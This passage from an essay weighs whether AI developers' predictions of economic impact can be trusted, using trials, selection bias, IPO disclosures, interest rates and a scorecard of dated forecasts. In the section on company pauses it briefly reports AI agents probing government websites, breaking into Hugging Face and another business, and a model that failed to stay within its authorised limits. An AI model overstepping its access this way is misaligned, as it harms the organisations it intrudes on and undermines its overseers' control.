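Developers know more than economists about which tasks the next model will be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how many tasks people will keep doing because the law requires it, customers prefer it, or nobody has reorganised the work.

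Someone who expects AI to improve relatively slowly can still expect it to have large economic effects. In their debate, Erdil expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did, but Erdil also co-wrote one of the best-known arguments for explosive growth. The division is also not simply between builders and economists. Anton Korinek, an Anthropic-affiliated co-author of the paper on an intelligence explosion, is an economist. His *Economic Consequences of Frontier AI* (2024) models an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

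### Faster work and finished products

Programming is the best place to look for early economic effects of AI, because AI is good at it and AI companies rely heavily on AI for their own programming. But people have misjudged how much AI helps them program.

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Even after finishing, they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

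Outside experts did no better. The economics specialists METR asked predicted time savings of 39%, and the machine learning specialists predicted 38%. The trial is therefore evidence against trusting anyone's impression of how much time AI saves, including that of people who use it every day.

In METR's 2026 follow-up, which used newer tools, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits the estimate was 4% less. These figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers left out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is not good evidence about current tools, but the gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured times is still a reason for caution.

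Saving time on a task is also only the first step toward an economic effect. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes 2026 research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%. The number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Someone still has to decide what to build, check that the code works and persuade people to use the product. If AI speeds up only the coding, unfinished work piles up at the next stage. Amodei may therefore be entirely right that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, but we can infer little from that about how much their output of useful software has grown. The number of releases is a crude measure, since new releases may be better than old ones, and downloads may take time to catch up. But these difficulties arise even in software, the industry AI developers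 know best, where work seldom has to wait for laboratory experiments, trials on patients or building permits.

### When managers forecast better than analysts

Company managers and stock-market analysts offer a useful comparison, because both forecast the same companies' earnings and accountants later report the actual figures. Like AI developers, managers have private information. Managers know about orders, costs and plans that analysts can only guess at.

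*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared the accuracy of managers' and analysts' forecasts of companies' annual earnings. Managers did better when earnings depended on decisions inside the company that outsiders could not easily anticipate, for example when the company had unusually large inventories or was making a loss. Analysts did better when the company's fortunes moved with the wider economy, such as GDP or energy prices. Neither group had a clear advantage in forecasting developments that affected a whole industry.

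By analogy, an AI developer should be a good source on what the company's next model will do, and an economist should be a better source on productivity growth. The analogy is imperfect because earnings forecasts are made about a year ahead and analysts can learn from thousands of past results, while nobody has a record of forecasting the effects of machines that can do research. The analysts' advantage also depends on the economy behaving roughly as it did before, and many developers doubt that it will.

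### The developers' reply

A developer can answer that economists are treating past bottlenecks as permanent. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to work out how to rearrange them, and an electric motor could not help with that. An AI system might redesign the factory, write the training manual and find a cheaper way to build the power station. Amodei similarly predicts that AI systems will find ways around many obstacles over time.

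Some of the experts in the survey agreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those with the highest growth forecasts often expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh everything that might slow the economy down. Even the more cautious economists thought AI could add most to growth through research. Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on the past, because the survey showed a chart of historical growth next to each question.

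The reply is strongest against estimates like Acemoglu's, which count savings on tasks that AI can already help with and leave out new discoveries. It is weaker against the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario. Those economists had read that AI could do years of research in months or even days and that robots could work in any home or factory, and they still expected growth of 3.5%. They doubted that discoveries would quickly become output.

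The obstacles that Amodei himself lists, such as the speed at which cells grow and laws change, are good reasons for that doubt.

The economists could still be wrong in a way their data would not show. A forecaster who studied growth before 1750 would have found no example of an economy growing by 2% a year for a century, and would have had a sound historical argument against expecting the Industrial Revolution. The lack of precedent for 10% growth is the same kind of evidence, so it justifies starting with a low probability but not a probability of zero.

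The two sides make different predictions about software. If AI removes its own bottlenecks by taking over testing, reviewing and planning, releases and their use should begin to catch up with the amount of code. They had not yet done so in the figures from Demirer and colleagues.

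## Can selection and incentives explain developers' optimism?

Early access to new models explains only a small part of why company leaders expect so much more from AI than most outside experts do. Other explanations don't assume that leaders know something outsiders don't. People who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to build it, people who build it profit when others share their expectations, and most people underestimate how long their own projects will take. These explanations affect how much a listener should learn from a prediction, but they can't show that it is false.

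### Optimists go into AI

Suppose that 1,000 people know the same amount about AI, and 100 of them expect it to transform the world within 15 years. If 20% of these believers go to work in AI but only 4% of the others do, believers will be 20 of the 56 who join, or 36%. If the believers who join are also five times as likely as their colleagues to found a company, about 74% of founders will be believers, compared with 10% of the original group, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

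This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people's views influence whether they join the group that a journalist or researcher later questions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to estimate how large it is. The evidence is a collection of public predictions about human-level AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the predictions by who made them and works out the year by which each person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. The predictions made since 2000 look like this:

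| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts concludes that selection bias probably causes a difference no larger than this between the two groups, because knowledge, wishful thinking and other causes may explain part of the gap.

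The 18-year gap is an upper limit on the effect of selection only if expertise doesn't make people's forecasts later. Selection accounts for less than 18 years if AGI researchers know things that justify earlier dates, and could account for all 18 if their knowledge makes no difference. But if, for example, working on AGI teaches people how difficult it is and makes their dates 10 years later, selection must have moved the dates 28 years earlier to leave a gap of 18. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could work in either direction. In Karger and colleagues' survey, industry staff mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists did, so expertise may well make people more cautious.

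The estimate also comes from only 41 statements made over at least 12 years. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty between the least optimistic.

A similar gap exists today. The leaders have mostly predicted AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while LEAP's median expert expects it in 2050, if it arrives this century. Selection could explain the whole gap. But LEAP found no consistent difference between industry staff and other experts, and if optimism drew people into AI companies as strongly as in the example above, the staff's forecasts should have been noticeably more ambitious. Perhaps many of them joined for the salary or the interesting problems, or perhaps they joined because they were optimistic and became more cautious with experience.

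LEAP's result is much weaker evidence against selection bias among the leaders, who have been through more rounds of selection. A founder has to believe in AI enough to start a company, investors have to choose that founder over more cautious ones, and journalists have to find the founder worth quoting. Well-known critics go through some selection too, since an editor who wants a sceptic will probably not call someone who thinks AI is slightly overrated.

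### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion, including shares promised to employees and others. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

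OpenAI is still private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says the company wants to raise up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after investors showed too little interest in its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

At a value of $2 trillion, a 1% rise in Anthropic's share price is worth $20 billion to its shareholders. Each of the seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At the final price, those shares were worth about $280 million per founder. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year, so many people at the company have a strong financial interest in what investors in 2027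 believe about AI. Those investors include members of the public, for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

Developers also have incentives other than money to predict that AI will be important. A talented researcher may rather work on the most important technology in history than on a better search engine. A government that believes in AI's importance may offer contracts, or write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

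If money drove the leaders' claims, those claims should become bolder as more money is at stake. Amodei did become more outspoken. In 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61 billion, he said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI systems became more powerful. But his most ambitious forecasts, including the doubled lifespan, date from 2024. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing he called the arrival of machine intelligence "one of the seminal moments in human history". In the company's video for investors, he said humanity could create an "age of miracles" "if we do this right". Neither remark is bolder than what he had written two years earlier, when far less money was at stake.

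Altman's beliefs also came before his company. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Selection explains both cases better than financial incentives do. Incentives may still discourage people from changing their minds, though. A chief executive who began to doubt that AI would transform the economy would have a financial incentive worth hundreds of billions of dollars not to say so.

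### What companies say when investors can sue

American law punishes only some exaggerations. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids misleading investors about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and it covers private companies as well as listed ones. But courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Pichai's remark that AI is more profound than fire is a clear case of puffery, so he would face little legal risk even if he didn't believe it.

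The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also protects more specific forecasts. Investors who sue a listed company over a forecast generally lose if the company attached meaningful warnings to it, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection does not cover initial public offerings.

The rules are much stricter for a prospectus, the document a company must give investors when it offers shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for an important false statement there even if nobody meant to deceive. The Supreme Court treated opinions somewhat more leniently in *Omnicare* (2015), holding that an opinion does not become an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the company must hold the opinion it states, and must not leave out facts that would make a reasonable investor see the basis for that opinion very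 differently.

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that regulators have not vouched for the filing's accuracy, so investors' main safeguard is the threat of lawsuits.

Anthropic is more cautious in its prospectus than its founders are in public. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's forecast that AI would probably be able to train its own successor unaided before 2029. In the prospectus, Anthropic says only that its growing use of AI in research "may cause" capabilities to advance faster than safety work (quoted in Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*). Amodei has written that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, while in the prospectus Anthropic mentions that AI could help cure diseases such as cancer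 (Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*). Anthropic claims the fastest adoption by businesses of any technology in history, but it tells investors not to expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

The cautious version is not reliable evidence of what the founders think. Lawyers remove confident predictions because the company can lose a lawsuit over them, whether or not the founders believe them. Interviews are biased in the opposite direction, because bold claims attract attention and founders risk nothing by making them.

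The warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence for a similar reason. A company must describe the important risks to its business, and omitting one can be much more expensive than including an unnecessary warning. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risks over 93 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

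Anthropic's IPO filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The State of AI had expected the company's lawyers to describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. But thezvi's close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger compared with its usual message.

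Optimistic claims in a prospectus deserve more attention, because the company has a legal reason to leave them out. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that AI may cause economic disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude". It also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative impact of $22.5 trillion on the world economy through 2031, and says that this is probably too low.

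That estimate allows a rough comparison with electricity. World output was $118 trillion last year. If IDC's figure means extra output, and AI raises growth by the same amount each year from 2026 to 2031, that amount is about 0.9 percentage points. Output would be 0.9% higher in the first year, 1.8% in the second and 5.4% in the sixth, and the gains would add up to about $22 trillion. The 0.9 points is slightly below Crafts's figure of 0.98 points for electricity in the 1920s.

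So Anthropic has told investors, in a document it is liable for, something close to the claim that AI will match or exceed electricity. The comparison is loose because IDC's total may include AI spending that replaces other spending.

### The planning fallacy

Even without a financial motive, leaders may also get dates wrong because they overlook how long similar projects took. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo describe Kahneman's time on a team in Israel that was designing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years, yet his own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The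 team finished eight years later.

Kahneman and Lovallo say that the team had taken an inside view, in which people imagine the steps of their own project and add up the time each will take. An outside view starts from the results of similar projects. The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early because people can picture the steps they have planned but not the many things that might go wrong. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had earlier named this error the planning fallacy.

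In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. Students, for example, expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56. This is a good reason to add some time to a developer's predicted date for its own next system. The finding applies less clearly to forecasts of AI's impact, because organizations such as hospitals and factories will do most of the adopting, so developers are predicting how long other people's work will take.

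The planning fallacy leads people to underestimate how long a project will take, but it doesn't make them think the finished project will be ten times more important than it is. At most, it explains why a leader predicts 2030 instead of 2045.

Developers can also reply that the outside view requires comparable cases. A forecaster who uses electricity as the comparison will expect a delay of about 40 years, and one who uses recent improvements in AI will expect very little. Lovallo and Kahneman conceded in their 2003 article *Delusions of Success* that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent. This limitation matters far more here than for most projects, because the developers' central claim is that AI has no precedent.

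### What the companies risk

A costly signal is a statement or act that requires a greater sacrifice from someone who doesn't believe what it conveys than from someone who does. A podcast interview is not a costly signal, because sincere and insincere guests both give up an hour.

The companies' spending seems to pass that test easily, since nobody who thought AI was a fad would sign contracts this large. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

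But signing the commitments doesn't require believing that AI will have a greater impact than electricity either. Spread over ten years, they come to about $90 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. Anthropic could pay this by becoming an extremely successful software company. Also, if demand for AI collapsed, the company's investors, lenders and suppliers would bear most of the losses, while the founders would still have the proceeds of the shares they had sold. Those sales are weak evidence of doubt, though, because people with nearly all their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some shares, and the founders have also pledged to give away 80% of theirs.

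The pauses of 2026 were costly in a different way, because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers and trying to raise $30 billion. In August, it suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

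The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI believes its current models can do serious damage, since a company that talked about danger only to impress customers would presumably have released the model. But they are very little evidence of what OpenAI expects for the economy in the 2030s. They followed real incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and another incident could have brought lawsuits. An executive who considered AI ordinary software might therefore have paused too, just as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes.

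Some employees have risked or given up their own money. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, although OpenAI later let him keep them. In September 2026, about two months before the listing, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares were his to keep, according to NDTV. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes a researcher who quit Anthropic that month and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

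Resignations like these are probably the best evidence of sincerity that anyone in the industry has offered. They are a useful signal because money is worth less to people who expect a catastrophe within a few years, which makes it easier for them to give up. But the people who resign are a small minority, and they are giving up money over AI's dangers. Whether AI will add a percentage point to economic growth is a largely separate question.

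A company gives up much less by calling for regulation, at least until a government acts. In June 2026 Anthropic recommended that the world keep the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of frontier AI. A pause by every developer would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and Anthropic could safely assume that its rivals would not agree to one soon. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. On the day of the listing, however, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment" of AI for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and he did not make this conditional on what competitors did. Delaying a profitable model while competitors continued would be far more convincing than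 the promise.

Sincere predictions can also be wrong. LeCun has built a company on his doubts about language models, while other founders have staked far larger sums on developing them. They may all be sincere, but they cannot all be right about what these models will become. A costly act rules out lying as the explanation for a false statement, but it doesn't rule out error, which is more common.

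### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think the leaders' warnings are advertisements. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise salvation through AI and people who predict doom both greatly overestimate the technology's power. Both messages can therefore help to sell it. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called Anthropic's June warning about AI that builds its own successors "great marketing".

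On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted its plans for an IPO. Three days later it published its warning, *When AI builds itself*, and the timing made people suspicious. According to Scientific American, sceptics saw such statements as a way to draw regulators' attention to frontier AI while the company kept racing toward it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, covers the same dates but rejects the charge of hypocrisy.

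The warnings have also created problems for developers that a marketing campaign would try to avoid. Moran reports that advocacy organisations are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A company's past warnings could be used as evidence of what it knew. Anthropic also admits in its prospectus that it may be unable to buy enough insurance against a catastrophe. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's admission that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors.

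Nobody has measured whether the warnings help or hurt sales overall. Anthropic's estimated value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in the months around Amodei's September essay, but Reuters reported that the fall came after the company had shown investors some of its finances, and growth was slowing too. Without knowing how the warnings affect profit, a listener can't infer much about motives from the warnings alone. The theory that the warnings are marketing also fits some of them better than others. A general remark that AI may be too powerful to control makes the product sound impressive, but a bank thinking of buying the product would find it much less attractive to read that the company's own agents broke into another business.

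Even critics of the hype can accept much of the leaders' claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a coming superintelligence and expect its effects to take decades. But they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They could therefore rank AI level with electricity on Silver's scale and still disagree with Amodei about nearly everything that will happen in the next ten years.

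### What interest rates would show

Investors also bet on the future, and most of them don't work for AI companies. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. They start from a standard formula:

r ≈ ρ + θg + δ

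Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how impatient people are, and g is the growth rate of consumption. θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies.

People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and even less if they expect to be dead. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to attract savings. Interest rates should therefore rise if investors believe either the leaders' promises or their warnings. Chow and colleagues also found that real interest rates have tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. In an earlier essay, from January 2023, they had concluded that rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

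*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also predicts that if investors expected transformative AGI, the companies producing it would be expensive and the companies it could replace would be cheap. Anthropic's high value fits the first half of this prediction, but investors would also pay a lot for a company they expected to dominate business software.

Interest rates are less sensitive to small probabilities than the argument may suggest. Suppose that if transformative AI arrives before a bond is repaid, the repayment will be worth almost nothing to its owner, who will be either very rich or dead. A 25% chance of this lowers the bond's value by 25%. Over 30 years, a rise of only about 1 percentage point in the yearly interest rate makes up for that:

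| Chance of transformative AI before repayment | Extra interest on a 10-year bond | Extra interest on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Interest rates often move by a percentage point or two for ordinary reasons. The yield on 30-year American inflation-protected bonds was below zero for much of 2021 and above 2% by 2024. Central banks had raised rates and governments were borrowing heavily, so the increase is poor evidence that investors had started to believe Amodei. But it weakens an argument that depended on rates being low.

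Interest rates are hard to interpret for other reasons too. If workers fear that AI will take their jobs, they may save more, which would push rates down. Well-informed investors who disagree with everyone else should be able to profit by betting on higher rates, but they might have to wait many years, and they could not collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Most investors may also have given the question little thought. If they take their views about AI from economists and newspapers, bond prices will mostly reflect outside opinion, and treating them as separate evidence against the leaders would count that opinion twice.

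The argument remains useful against the most extreme claims. If investors were confident of the 30% annual growth that Hassabis's prediction implies, the effect on the bond market would be obvious without a formula. But the argument is nearly useless for the comparison with electricity. With θ equal to 1, an extra percentage point of growth would raise the interest rate by 1 point if investors were certain of it, and by about a third of a point if they gave it a 35% chance. A central bank can move rates by almost that much in a single meeting.

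## How accurate have developers' dated predictions been?

Once a prediction's date has passed, people can compare it with what happened instead of guessing whether bias distorted it. Most of the leaders' best-known statements have no deadline, so they can never be checked this way. But developers have also made narrower predictions with dates, and several of those have come due.

The table shows recent cases. The wording of several comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series of AI forecasts and verdicts on those that have come due. The unemployment forecast is Axios's paraphrase from its interview with Amodei.

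| Developer | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | End of 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | AI surpassed experts at some tasks but not in general | Wrong |
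| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", AI that can "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | AI could do programming tasks lasting hours, under supervision | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "in three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025 | Wrong |
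| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months, AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Did not happen, but he said "may" |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | 4.0% in November 2026 | Open |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | "Models will be able to autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | A model managed 12-hour tasks about half the time | Right |
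| OpenAI, October 2025 | Goal of an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI announced success on 6 September | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | AI produced new mathematical proofs | Right |
| Peter McCrory (Anthropic), July 2026 | "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now" | July 2027 | 4.2% in June 2026, 4.0% in November | Open |

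### Whose code did Amodei mean?

Amodei made his predictions about code on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of "all the code produced" anywhere. That interpretation was reasonable, because he was answering a question about AI's effect on employment and did not limit his claim to one company. However, he introduced the 90% prediction with "what we are finding" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), which suggests that he was extrapolating from Anthropic's own work.

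If he meant all code, he was wrong by a wide margin. AI Productivity (2026) puts AI's share of code at about 25% at Google in late 2024 and roughly 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025. In February 2026, Google's parent company told investors that coding agents wrote about half of its code.

Under the narrower interpretation, the prediction looks better but still wrong. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* about seven months after Amodei spoke. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams. It might also have been close to 90% overall if the count included single-use scripts, but people don't usually count those when they discuss how much code an engineer has written.

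Amodei judged his own prediction more favorably. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code there, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. In a February 2026 interview, he said it had happened "at least at some places" (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

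According to a more careful figure that Anthropic published later, Claude had written more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative because the company cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand.

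The prediction was therefore right about the direction but wrong about the date. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who expected it to stay there would have been much further off than Amodei by the following spring. Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) checked the prediction after a year, in the expectation that it would look laughable, and concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly because his remarks were too facile.

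Redwood Research also estimated how much credit a doubter deserves. It interprets "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. A doubter who gave failure a 75% chance would have put about twice as much probability on what happened. Measured in bits, this advantage is log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1. One bit is the advantage of someone who knows how a coin will land over someone who gives each side 50%. Redwood's own forecaster claims an advantage of slightly more than one bit, so this failed prediction alone is modest evidence against Amodei's judgement.

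Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code. Amodei himself told Patel that the 90% threshold was "a very weak criterion". He distinguished it from AI doing 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, and from a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He expected that fall too, but gave no date for it.

### The unemployment forecast

Amodei's most famous forecast about jobs has three and a half years left. Axios reported in May 2025 that he thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026) and 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier (ConsumerAffairs, *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*, 2026).

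About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November. For the unemployment rate to reach 10%, roughly 10 million more would have to be looking for work. That would be a large increase, but it could still happen before May 2030. The rate rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, looked for early signs of what his chief executive had predicted and mostly did not find them. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he compared workers by how much of their job people use Claude to automate. Unemployment had not risen faster among the workers most exposed by this measure than among the least exposed, although companies had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. McCrory also made the forecast in the table. If unemployment rises, that forecast will be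 hard to score because he added "at least not because of AI".

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since his original forecast in May 2025. In May 2026 he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later he suggested that significant, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anyone judging his accuracy fairly in 2030 will have to use the original forecast, regardless of which later statement proves more accurate.

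A forecast that something "could" happen also can't be proved false by a single outcome. If unemployment never reaches 10%, Amodei can truthfully reply that he described a possibility. A long series of such forecasts can still be informative. Suppose a leader says on ten unrelated subjects that something could happen, and means a probability of at least 25% each time. The chance that none of the ten happens would then be at most 0.75^10, or about 6%, so ten failures would suggest that the leader's "could" meant much less than 25%.

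Other predictions about jobs are harder to use. Garicano's *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* quotes Altman as saying in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". Altman sounds more certain than Amodei, but he gave no date or number of jobs, so nobody can score his prediction. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reported that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, thought the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026. This prediction has a deadline, but companies could abolish the title and keep the engineers.

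### Dates that move

Musk has repeatedly predicted that AI will overtake people within about a year. In 2024, he said it would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025, he said digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". *2025 in AI predictions* judges the 2024 forecast mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to evaluate.

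Predictions about self-driving cars followed a similar pattern over a longer period. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2025) counted only four to eight Tesla taxis without a person in the car about eight months after the service began, while Musk promised widespread service by the end of 2026. The scorecard is anonymous, so its count is weak evidence, but Musk's prediction for 2020 was wrong whatever the exact number. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was by then selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, so Musk was right that driverless taxis were possible but wrong about when Tesla would have them.

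Forecasters should change their dates in response to new evidence, but a well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next change. If someone's dates nearly always move later, they could have noticed the pattern and chosen a later date in the first place. Unlike Musk, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has kept the same date for more than a decade, giving AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He remarked in 2025 that this now meant within three years.

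Amodei and Anthropic have given several dates for powerful AI, which makes it hard to say when they will have been wrong:

- In January 2025, Amodei said 2026 or 2027.
- In March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields was two, three or maybe four years away, with 70 or 80% confidence. That period ends in March 2029.
- Also in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027".
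- In February 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years.

These statements are consistent, because someone can think an event is likely by 2027 and almost certain by 2036. But they would let Anthropic point to a later date if the earliest one passes. In 2025, Redwood Research worried that the company would be slow to admit a mistake about early 2027. The written forecast is the best one to judge Anthropic by, because the company chose its words in advance and listed the abilities it meant. Those abilities are close to the ones in Amodei's 2024 essay.

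Other employees continue to make dated predictions. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview published in November 2026 that AI better than top experts in nearly every field was about 1.3 years away. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) gives the date as the end of 2027, but 1.3 years after publication would be March 2028. The deadline for Lin's prediction could therefore differ by three months, depending on when he gave the interview.

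### Theorems and research interns

Some of developers' most accurate predictions are technical. When OpenAI began training GPT-4, it used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power to estimate how well the finished model would predict text. The estimate was accurate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). But OpenAI didn't publish the estimate until it published the result, so outsiders cannot know whether it made similar estimates that were wrong.

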